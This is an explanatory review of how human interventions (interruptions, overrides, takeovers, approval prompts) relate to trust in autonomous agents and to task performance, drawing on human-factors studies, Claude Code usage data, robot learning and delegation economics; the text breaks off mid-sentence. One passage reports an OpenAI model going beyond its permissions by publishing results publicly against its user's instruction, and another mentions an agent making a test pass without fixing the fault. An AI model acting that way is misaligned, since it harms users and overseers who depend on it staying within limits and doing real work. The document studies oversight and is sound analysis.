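# How human interventions affect trust in autonomous agents and how well the work gets done

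## What counts as an intervention, and how trust and performance are measured

A human *intervention* is any act by which a person stops, changes or replaces what an autonomous agent is doing after giving it a task. The *agent* is a machine system that acts on its own until it finishes the task or someone stops it. It may be a robot, a self-driving car, or a program built on a language model that writes and runs code. The *supervisor* is the person who handed over the task and can still step in. Economists, who study the same arrangement between people, call this person the *principal*. *Delegation* means handing over a task together with some freedom in how to do it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked since the 1980s what makes people rely on automation. The question now also arises in programming and office work, where people use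 language-model agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Suppose a developer asks it to move an old billing program to a new database. The agent reads files, edits them and runs tests until it finishes, asks a question, or the developer stops it. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. During a long stretch, the developer can watch the agent's commands. If she halts the agent because it is editing the wrong folder, that is an *interruption*, an intervention that the person starts unasked while the agent is working. If she makes it keep a date format it had decided to drop, that is an *override*, which replaces the agent's decision with the person's. If she writes the rest of the code herself, that is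 a *takeover*, in which the person does all or part of the task in the agent's place. The terms overlap, since an interruption may well end in a takeover.

### Who starts it, what it changes, and when

The agent can also stop on its own and hand over control or ask the person a question. This is a *request for help*, which driving researchers call a takeover request. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) distinguishes requests for help from interruptions by the supervisor, in an experiment with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The supervisor ends up steering the robot's arm with a joystick in both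 cases, but only an interruption shows that she judged the robot might fail.

Interventions also differ in how much they change. If a person refuses one command, the plan stays in place and the agent may achieve the same result another way. Rejecting the plan changes every later step, and cancelling the task ends the delegation.

The timing of an intervention affects what people learn about the agent. Supervisors in the grocery experiment had to interrupt before the robot tried to pick up the object, so nobody found out whether it would have succeeded. A developer who rewrites a finished function after its tests fail knows what the agent produced. Intervening early gives up that knowledge but can prevent damage, including from actions that can't be undone later, such as sending an email to a customer.

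An *approval prompt* stops the agent until the person allows its next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Only refusing the action or changing the command meets the definition of an intervention, because approval just delays what the agent would have done anyway.

Most of the commands probably deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. Anthropic nevertheless takes it as a sign that many people click by reflex. The company was arguing for a feature that removes most prompts, but Simon Willison, an independent software developer, also thinks confirmation fatigue is real. An approval rate is hard to interpret unless we know what people were approving. Users reject 39% of whole plans, a higher rate than for commands, and this may be partly because developers have preferences about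 plans and few about routine commands.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the dominant definition of trust in this research, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A person has no need to trust an agent if they can predict its every move or would lose nothing if it failed.

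*Reliance* is letting the agent act, whatever the person feels about it. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude in that chain and reliance is the behaviour, but many other things affect reliance. A supervisor may trust an agent but lack the time to set it up, or distrust it but leave it running because she has too much else to do. Her confidence in her own skill also affects whether she relies on it.

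Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See describe this as the most widely accepted definition of its time. By this definition, a developer who lets an agent run only because she can stop it at any moment shows little trust. She may still think well of the agent, which Lee and See would count as trust. Being able to intervene could therefore make people more willing to delegate without changing their trust in the 1995 sense.

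*Calibrated trust* matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capability *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of it *distrust*. They use *resolution* to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a supervisor trusts a robot that succeeds 60% of the time about as much as one that succeeds 95% of the time, that trust has poor resolution. They use *specificity* to describe trust that attaches to particular functions, as when a developer trusts an agent to write tests but doesn't trust it with the database.

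Parasuraman and Riley named the matching errors in behaviour in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, which they blame most often on false alarms. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Misuse thus means intervening too seldom, and disuse means intervening too often or never delegating, though how many interventions are too many depends on how good the agent is.

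### How researchers measure trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use. Questionnaires are the most familiar. The most cited one has twelve items, including whether the system is reliable and whether it is deceptive; another has forty and is meant for use before and after a session. A long questionnaire covers several aspects of trust, but answering it interrupts the task, so researchers give it rarely and miss any changes in trust in between. Kohn and colleagues also found that the most common method was a scale created for the particular study, often a single question. This makes results hard to compare across studies.

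A short rating after every trial captures more of the changes in trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid on a screen for odd-looking circles, alongside an automated searcher that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of those it had found. After each of 63 trials, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they trusted the searcher. The researchers shortened an established questionnaire to three statements, one of them about trust, to reduce repetition for participants.

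The remaining option is to infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people follow the agent's advice, how long they hesitate, and how often they check its work or intervene. Some laboratories also measure physical signs, such as how often people look at the agent's part of the screen. Collecting behavioural data does not disturb the task or depend on people's insight into their own attitudes. Kohn and colleagues class intervention as the opposite of reliance and a sign of distrust. They also call inferring trust from behaviour risky, because workload and the stakes affect behaviour too, and they advise asking people directly as well.

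There is evidence that the advice is needed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites some studies that found a strong link between what people say about their trust and what they do, and others in which the two did not match. Researchers in one of the latter described a "trust reliance paradox". *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) explains that two people may both decide to rely on a system when only one thinks it trustworthy, and their behaviour would not show the difference. Dekarske and colleagues warn that a measure of reliance may measure only reliance, not trust.

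### Why a count of interventions cannot stand in for distrust

A study can't test whether frequent interventions lower trust if it measures trust by counting interventions. People who intervene often will score low on trust however much they trust the agent, so any data would appear to confirm the effect.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with distrust. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by apparent reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. These reasons are the model's guesses, and the list is not exhaustive. Some of the corrections surely reflect doubt about the agent, but a user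 who interrupts because the requirements changed has expressed no opinion of it, and measuring distrust by simply counting interruptions would wrongly include that user.

The grocery experiment is careful, but it still makes the assumption. Mangalindan and colleagues labelled each trial a "reliable" experience for the supervisor if the robot succeeded, and a "faulty" one if the robot failed or the supervisor interrupted. They counted interruptions as faulty because they took the supervisor to have stepped in believing the robot would fail. They then used the labels and the actions of 33 students to fit a statistical model with a hidden state, high trust or low trust, that changes from trial to trial. With hard objects, the model gives a 6% chance that a supervisor interrupts when trust is high and 57% when it is low.

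Those numbers are consistent with the idea that distrust leads to interventions, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the fitting procedure chose the hidden state partly for how well it explained interventions. Interruptions and failures also share a label, so the model has only one estimate of how either affects later trust.

The researchers checked the model against trust ratings that they had not used to fit it. Participants gave these ratings on an 11-point scale each time the robot cleared a shelf. The model's estimate of high trust rose with the ratings, which is a fair reason to call the hidden state trust. But nobody chose the three lowest ratings, so the check is weakest at low trust, where the model places most interruptions. The check also does not test the labelling of interruptions. Measuring how a takeover affects trust requires asking people about their trust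 separately from the takeover, ideally before and after it.

### Three kinds of performance

"Performance" can mean what the agent achieves without human intervention, which most capability tests of AI models measure. It can also mean how well the person does on their other work. Much of the gain from delegation comes from that work, and *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that people with two tasks usually respond faster on the side task when they trust the system handling the main one. *Team performance* is the combined result of the person and the agent, counting the person's time and attention. Some researchers have used team performance as a proxy for trust. Kohn and colleagues accept this only under strict control and with automation that never errs, since following such a system always helps.

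Under the scoring rule of Mangalindan and colleagues, the three can diverge. The team earns 3 points when the robot collects an object alone, 1 when it asks for help, and 0 when the supervisor interrupts, and loses 4 when the robot fails. With hard objects the robot succeeds 75% of the time, so leaving it alone earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, against 0 for an interruption. If the robot's chance of success is *p*, interrupting raises the expected score only when 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) is below zero, which means *p* is below 4/7 (about 57%). A supervisor who cannot tell which attempts will fail should therefore never interrupt this robot.

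Without intervention, the robot would collect 15 of 20 hard objects and fail on the other 5. For illustration, we assume that the supervisor always succeeds when she takes over and that each takeover takes a minute from her other work.

| What the supervisor does | Objects collected | Team score | Minutes lost from other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Takes over the 5 attempts that would fail | 20 | 45 | 5 |
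| Takes over those 5 and 10 that would succeed | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Taking over the five bad attempts raises the team's score by 20 points and takes five minutes from the supervisor's own work. If she also takes over ten good ones, all 20 objects still end up in the bin, but the score is lower than if she had done nothing. Anyone who counted only objects would miss this and call the result a success. The robot's own ability stays at 75%, but in the middle row every attempt it finishes is a success because the takeovers removed the failures. A supervisor who judged it only by its finished attempts would come to trust it too much.

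The result also depends on the penalty for failure. If the penalty for a collision were 40 points instead of 4, interrupting would give a higher expected score whenever the chance of success was below 93%, and the supervisor would do better to stop the robot at every hard object.

### Three views and four questions

Some people think frequent intervention makes delegation safe and acceptable, because people hand over more work when they can take it back. Others, drawing on the economic theory of delegation, argue that frequent intervention wastes what people hoped to gain by delegating. A third view is that trust should follow the agent's record, and that interventions matter mainly as evidence of how good the agent is.

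These views make different predictions on four points. The first is how a takeover affects trust. Advocates of frequent intervention expect trust to survive or grow, whereas those who go by the record expect it to change only as far as the takeover revealed something about the agent. The second is whether overrides improve the result. The case for frequent intervention loses its main support if people mostly replace good decisions with worse ones, while the case for holding back weakens if they mostly catch errors. The third is whether people who seldom intervene can still do it well. Holding back is harder to defend if they can't, for instance because their attention drifts while the agent works. The fourth is whether users of AI agents learn when to step in, since going by the record helps only those whose interventions come to track the agent's actual errors.

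## The case for intervening often

People can favour intervening often even if they don't think they do the work better than the agent. They argue that more people will hand over work if they can correct it, that people value making decisions for its own sake, that agents can learn from corrections, and that someone must be ready to stop an agent before a rare disaster. The evidence is good for some of these claims and thin for others. Several of the best findings are also about being able to intervene, which doesn't require intervening often.

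### Control makes people willing to delegate

People often refuse to hand a task to a machine that would do it better than they would. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey describe their earlier experiments on this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). People rejected a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. Every forecasting algorithm makes mistakes, so people with this aversion will end up rejecting almost all of them. The researchers suspected that people would accept an algorithm's errors if they could correct some of them.

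In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student. A statistical model based on data from thousands of students used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers varied how far anyone who chose the model could change its forecasts. A second experiment with 816 people online varied the size of the permitted change.

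| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In both experiments, the people who could make changes also forecast more accurately and earned more than those who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were, and not because they were more skilled at forecasting.

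About as many people chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. Participants also adjusted less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved forecasts by 5.0 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3. These results support giving people control much more than they support using that control often.

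In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept its forecasts. The people who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Being able to intervene may therefore have made some people more willing to give up that ability. However, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out in a footnote, the people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they never found out how badly they would have done.

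One objection is that the harm from people's corrections may outweigh the benefit of their willingness to delegate. In the second round of the third experiment, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, about the same as the 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10. People who adjusted it without limit were off by 20.3, and people who ignored it by 24.5.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters to limit people's adjustments. Suppose 47% of people accept a model they can't change and 71% accept one they can, as in the second experiment, and that everyone else relies on their own judgement. With the errors from the third experiment, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5 percentiles if nobody can change the model, and 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 19.8 if people can adjust it a little. If they can adjust it without limit and 71% still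 accept it, the average error returns to about 21.5, which cancels the benefit of getting more people to use the model.

The numbers are only indicative, because the calculation mixes two experiments and people chose their own methods in the second round. In the first experiment, people who saw every forecast and could change it freely did better than those given an all-or-nothing choice, probably because seeing the model's forecast first kept them from guessing wildly. Earlier studies of overrides also found some benefit where the forecaster had information that the algorithm lacked.

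It is unclear how far these findings carry over to agents. Adjusting a number takes seconds, whereas correcting a coding agent may mean reading its past half hour of work. The effect does extend beyond statistical models to human forecasters. In a supplementary experiment, letting people make small changes raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

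Control may also be only one of several things that keep people using a machine after it fails. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Those who felt that AI made them more capable mostly kept using it after errors, even serious ones. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce one. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. This suggests that usefulness can have some of the effect that Dietvorst and colleagues attribute to control. But the researchers recruited only daily users, so the sample leaves out anyone who had stopped using chatbots because of their mistakes.

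### People value the decision itself

Supporters of frequent intervention can also argue that accuracy doesn't account for the enjoyment of choosing. If a person likes choosing the hotel for her own holiday, she loses nothing by replacing an agent's good choice with her own, even if hers is no better or slightly worse.

Economists call this the *intrinsic* value of a decision right, as opposed to its *instrumental* value, which comes from getting better results. It is hard to measure because people also keep control for other reasons, such as doubting that the other party will work hard or disliking risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate these motives and put a price on the right itself.

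A participant in the experiment can keep control of a project or hand it to another person. Whoever has control chooses a version of the project and how much effort to put in, and more effort makes success more likely. The participant states in advance the minimum effort the other person must put in for her to hand over control, so her answer doesn't depend on how hard she expects that person to work. At that threshold, she should be indifferent between the gamble over money she gets by keeping control and the one she gets by giving it up.

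The researchers then present the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and find the certain sum of money that she thinks is worth as much as each. Because she prices both gambles herself, this accounts for her attitude to risk. If she cares only about money, the two sums should be equal. If she instead values the gamble from keeping control at 100 points and the gamble from giving it up at 115, then the right to decide was worth 15 points to her, because she required that much extra to give it up.

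A large majority of participants put a positive value on intervening. This is good evidence that the preference exists, so a measure of team performance based only on results and time will understate what some supervisors get from intervening.

The study is weaker evidence for intervening often in an agent's work. Participants gave up control to another person, and people may object to that more, or less, than to giving it up to a program. They also chose once who would be in charge, rather than stepping in repeatedly after delegating. Valuing control can also reduce earnings, because a participant who insists on 115 points before she gives up a gamble worth 100 will turn down offers that would have left her with more. She may accept that loss if the money is hers, but when an employee supervises an agent, she enjoys the control while her employer bears the loss from the worse result.

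*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before about their preferences for AI agents. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, work, money and health, and each person judged one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. In 41% of cases people wanted it to do a lot or everything, and in 16% they wanted it to do nothing.

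The answers depended heavily on the task. On a scale from 0 for none to 4 for the entire task, travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People also rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker, or a team of both. The agent alone scored 3.02 out of 5, while the human worker and the team scored about the same as each other, at 3.41 and 3.43. Involving a person seems to make up for the lower trust in the agent.

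Some results fit the idea that people value doing things themselves. After adjusting for other differences, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. The association was small. One extra point of worry went with wanting 0.08 points less automation, whereas one extra point of trust in the agent went with wanting 0.47 points more. People who worry about fulfilment may also prefer to do the whole task themselves, which would leave no agent's work to intervene in.

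The researchers summarise people's written answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person stays involved or keeps the final say. One respondent wanted the agent to find possible appointment times but ask before confirming any. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself and 66% asked it to help or work alongside the person; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve, override or have the final decision.

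That last number suggests that demand for control is modest. It may be too low, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people who assume they can cancel a booking may not think to say so. It may also be too high, because respondents were judging imaginary agents and didn't have to answer any approval requests. It would be more informative to know how many checks people still want after a month of answering them.

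Nguyen and Nallaperuma (2026), in *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction*, propose a reason preferences might change with use. In their model, an agent's autonomy can feel like a reward, which builds trust, or like a threat to the person's control, which provokes resistance and makes her less willing to delegate the next decision. If they are right, the same setting could encourage one user and put off another, but the mechanism is still a proposal rather than a finding.

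### Corrections can teach the agent

An intervention is worth more if it improves all the agent's later work as well as the current task. The clearest examples come from robotics. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2025) describes training robot arms on jobs such as inserting a memory card into a circuit board, assembling furniture, and knocking a single block out of a tower with a whip.

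*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from a reward. Here the reward is 1 when the job is complete and 0 otherwise. A robot that moves at random will almost never insert a memory card, so it gets no reward to learn from. Human takeovers help it succeed often enough to learn.

1. The researchers train an image classifier to recognise from camera pictures whether the job is complete. It supplies the reward.
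2. A person steers the arm through the job a few dozen times at most, and the system stores these demonstrations.
3. The robot tries the job by itself while the person watches. If it gets stuck or is about to fail, she takes over with a hand controller, moves the arm back to a useful position, and lets go. The robot continues from there.
4. The system stores her corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's general experience. The robot's own movements go only into the general store. Each round of learning draws equally from both stores, so the corrections get more weight than their number alone would give them.
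5. The learning program updates its estimate of how good each movement is in each situation, and shifts the robot towards movements with higher estimates. Then the robot tries again.

The estimate in the last step works backwards from success. A movement's value is its immediate reward plus the slightly reduced value of the situation it leads to. If the reduction is 10% per step, a movement that leads to success ten steps later is worth 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, of the reward for success. A correction shows the robot a path from a bad position to a good one, and the value of the good position gradually spreads back along that path. Because the robot learns to get the reward rather than just copying the person, it can also find faster movements than the person's.

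Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the real robot. Their robots succeeded about twice as often on average as robots trained by imitation, and finished the job 1.8 times as fast. The operator intervened often at first, and the rate of intervention fell towards zero as the robot improved. The robots' success without help shows that they had learned, whereas the falling rate alone could mean that the operator had tired of intervening.

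How a person intervenes also matters. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long takeovers that successfully complete the job, especially early in training. Such takeovers would lead the learning program to overvalue the situations before them, as though the robot could have succeeded from there on its own. Short corrections that leave the robot to finish the job give the program more accurate information.

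This is strong evidence that frequent takeovers can improve an agent, but the improvement depends on conditions that many supervisors don't have. The agent has to learn from the corrections. When a developer stops a coding agent and tells it to use another date format, the correction usually carries over to later sessions only if someone saves it as an instruction or uses it to train the model. The robot also had a clear test of success, whereas a user who rewrites an agent's email may have a preference that nobody could score as right or wrong.

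Frequent intervention also takes up the person's time. Two hours of supervision is a lot for a ten-second job, which a person could do 720 times in the same period. It is worthwhile in a factory that will repeat the job many thousands of times, but probably not for something a household does once a week. Even where it is worthwhile, the case for frequent intervention applies mostly to training. An operator who kept correcting the robot as often after it had learned the job would only slow it down.

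### A rare disaster can outweigh a good average

Suppose an agent completes 999 out of 1,000 tasks without trouble, but the remaining one causes damage that takes 10,000 minutes, or about 21 working days, to repair. Even with this 99.9% success rate, the expected repair time is 10 minutes per task. A two-minute check of every task is therefore worthwhile if it lets a person prevent more than 20% of the disasters, because it then saves more than two minutes per task on average.

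*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a real example of the concern. During limited internal use, a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods went beyond its permissions. In one case, it published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only to a workplace chat service. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding tests based on the failures, better tools for users to inspect the work, and a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it.

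Being able to stop the model was valuable here, but the episode is a poor argument for frequent human interruptions. OpenAI withdrew the model altogether, and only after people had noticed a pattern of failures. It also found that every step in a run can look acceptable even when the run as a whole does something the user would never approve. A person who checks one step at a time could therefore intervene often and still miss the problem. In the calculation above, her *d* would be close to zero, and she would waste the two minutes on every task. OpenAI also treats needless interruptions as a drawback. It made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative, and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less without weakening them.

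How much checking is worthwhile also depends on what the agent can damage. An agent that can delete a company's records may justify a check on every task, even if it has never failed. If an agent only drafts replies that a person reads before sending, the worst outcome is a bad draft, so that person has little reason to interrupt the drafting.

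## The case for intervening rarely, from delegation theory

The calculation about rare disasters included only one drawback of checking, the two minutes it takes the supervisor. Economists who study delegation have identified others. A manager who keeps stepping in may lose the information that made delegating worthwhile, and an employee who expects her to step in may put in less effort. In these economists' models, the principal (such as a manager) and the agent (usually her employee) are both people. Some of the arguments depend on the agent being a person, so they fail when the agent is a machine.

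### Lost control and lost information

A manager delegates because her employee knows more than she does or has time she lacks, but he may have different goals. For example, an engineer may favour a technology he hopes to learn. A coding agent has no career interests, but it may still pursue the wrong goal, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault behind it.

Bengt Holmström began the formal study of this trade-off in the 1970s. Suppose a manager must decide how many hours to spend testing a product. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Her engineer knows the right number, but he is cautious and always wants to spend 10 hours more than that. Her loss is the square of the error, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

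If the manager decides alone, her best choice is 50 hours and her average loss is 833. If the engineer decides, the choice is always 10 hours too high and the manager's loss is 100.

She could also ask him and then decide herself. He would have a reason to exaggerate, so she could not believe an exact figure, but she could believe a rough answer. Suppose he says only whether the right number is below or above 30, and she then chooses the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the number is exactly 30, he wants 40 hours, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying. For every other number, the truth gets him closer to what he wants. Her average loss under this arrangement is 308.

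Holmström also considered letting the employee decide within limits. The best limit in this example is a cap of 90 hours, which slightly reduces her loss.

| Who decides | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|
| The manager alone | 833 |
| The manager, after a rough answer from the engineer | 308 |
| The engineer, without limits | 100 |
| The engineer, up to 90 hours | 87 |

A manager who insists on deciding therefore does worse than one who accepts the engineer's bias. Deciding alone would be better than giving him a free hand only if he wanted at least 29 hours too many.

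In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask him for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because an agent who faces a veto proposes what the principal will accept, so she learns less from his proposals about what he knows.

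This result would matter a great deal for AI agents if it applied to them, because almost everyone who supervises one keeps a veto. It applies only if the agent changes its proposals because someone might refuse them. If a coding agent would run the same command whether or not a person could stop it, the veto causes no loss of information.

The result also depends on what the principal can control. In *Informational control and organizational design*, a reply to Dessein, a principal who can limit the precision of the expert's information does better by asking for advice than by delegating to a perfectly informed expert, at least when their preferences are fairly close. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, found that a principal may also gain by giving up control of one activity and keeping control of another, because the agent then communicates better. This works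 only if the activities are complements. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse.

### Why an employee who expects interference tries less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can always reverse her employee's choice. But if she knows much less than he does, she approves whatever he proposes, because her own choice could easily be worse. He then has real authority without the right to decide. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands because she can't judge them is in the same position as the manager.

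In their model, the manager and the employee both investigate a set of possible projects. The manager has a probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, which rises with the effort she puts into monitoring. The employee has a probability *e* of learning it. If the manager knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the employee knows, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, they do nothing.

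Suppose the manager's favourite project is worth 100 points to her and the employee's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If monitoring is free, her expected payoff is

100*E* + 80*e*(1 − *E*).

The employee's effort gets him his favourite project only when the manager doesn't know enough to overrule him, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. He therefore works until the disutility of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) times the value of his favourite project to him. For a suitable disutility of effort, this gives *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*).

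| Manager's chance of knowing (*E*) | Employee's chance of finding a project (*e*) | Manager's payoff | Her payoff if *e* stayed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 61.0 | 71.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 66.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 82.6 | 92.8 |

With *E* at 0.3, the manager's own choices bring in 30 points and the employee's bring in 31.4. The total of 61.4 is less than the 64 she would earn if she never knew anything, even though her information is free. If the employee's effort had stayed at 0.8, she would have earned 74.8. His lower effort reduces her total by 13.4 points, which is more than the 10.8 points her information would otherwise have added.

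The harm is greatest when the manager knows the answer about 22% of the time. By 44% her payoff is back to 64, and above that she gains from using what she knows. So the example is an argument against occasional interference only when the manager is poorly informed.

Aghion and Tirole also limit the argument to work where nobody knows in advance which action is wrong. If both sides know what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, closer checking makes people behave better. Checking whether an AI agent has deleted files it was supposed to keep is more like checking for embezzlement, so a supervisor has no reason to avoid it for fear of reducing initiative.

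They also describe *contingent delegation*, an arrangement between requiring approval for everything and giving up control. The employee starts work without permission. The manager reviews it later and can stop it, but stopping it does her some harm, so she does so only if letting it continue would harm her more. Employees show more initiative under this arrangement than when they need prior approval, but less than when nobody can overrule them. A developer who lets a coding agent run and stops it only for serious mistakes is using something close to contingent delegation.

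### What carries over to machines

If an AI agent works just as hard after a user has rejected its last ten proposals, the last column of the table applies. The supervisor's payoff then rises with everything she learns, so protecting the agent's effort is no longer a reason to intervene rarely.

The case for intervening rarely could still hold if the agent learns from the times a person overrules it. An agent trained on records in which users rejected most of its unusual proposals might learn to make only obvious ones, much like an employee who has lost initiative. Takeovers improved the later behavior of the robot arms that Luo and colleagues trained, but it is unclear how often they make a machine's behavior worse.

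The effort argument can also apply to the people who set the agent up. If a manager rewrites everything that her developer's coding agent produces, the developer has little reason to write careful instructions or try an ambitious task. A supervisor who expects to take over every difficult part may likewise give the agent only easy work and never find out what else it can do. The value of the agent's work would then fall as she intervened more, even though the agent was as persistent as before.

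Monitoring also takes time, which is a reason for restraint regardless of anyone's feelings. If the agent's effort stays at 0.8, raising *E* from 0 to 0.3 gains the supervisor 10.8 points per task. If learning enough to raise *E* that far takes time worth more than 10.8 points, she should leave the agent alone.

The benefit of monitoring also shrinks as agents improve. In Aghion and Tirole's model, raising *E* by one percentage point adds 1 − *αe* points to the manager's payoff when her favourite project is worth 100, where *α* is the value to her of the agent's favourite project as a share of the value of her own. The gain is 0.36 points when *α* and *e* are both 0.8, and about 0.10 when both are 0.95. Checking a much better agent as closely as the old one would probably waste a supervisor's time, unless the better agent could do more damage.

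The model favors intervention by assuming that a manager who intervenes always knows the best project. If she sometimes only thought she knew, and her choices were worth less than 64 points on average, imposing them would lower the payoff even with a tireless agent.

### Promises not to interfere

A manager who would gain by interfering less could promise to do so, but she will be tempted to break the promise once the employee has done his work. Suppose he has found a project worth 80 to her, and she knows of one worth 100. Overruling him gains her 20 and can't reduce the effort he has already made. An employee who foresees this won't make the effort. Aghion and Tirole point out that such a promise isn't credible if the manager and employee deal with each other only once.

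*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) applies the problem to delegation within firms generally. The people at the top of a firm keep the legal right to decide. A boss can let a subordinate make a decision, but she can always take that power back, and no court will enforce her promise not to. She will keep the promise only if she would lose more in future by breaking it than she would gain today.

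The worked example shows roughly how many future tasks the manager must care about to keep her promise. Suppose she has promised never to intervene, and that if she breaks the promise, her employee will expect her to step in 30% of the time from then on. Breaking it gains her 20 points today but reduces what she gets from each later task from 64 points to 61.4. She will therefore keep the promise only if she cares about at least eight future tasks. If overruling him once would gain her 200 points, she would have to care about 76. Managers are therefore most likely to break a promise not to interfere when a decision is unusually important.

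Aghion and Tirole suggest a more modest promise, to intervene only when a project would do real harm. A manager who deals with many employees over time can build a reputation for keeping it. They show that a firm also gains by giving a manager more employees than she can properly watch. Each additional employee takes more of her attention than his direct contribution is worth, but all of them work harder because they know the manager can't look closely. A promise to play golf instead of checking would not have the same effect, because she could cancel the game and check after all.

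A user doesn't need to promise an AI agent anything. However, a company that gives each developer ten agents to supervise creates the same kind of overload. Its developers intervene less, but the agents don't put in the extra effort that makes overload worthwhile in the model. If the agents sometimes make serious mistakes, the company may be worse off.

### Experiments on control between people

The theory predicts that people will respond to how often someone overrules them. Laboratory experiments suggest that they also respond to what they infer from being controlled about the other person's opinion of them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this in a two-player game. One player received 120 points and chose how many to pass to the other, the principal, who received twice that number. Before this choice, the principal decided whether to require a small minimum,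 which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version.

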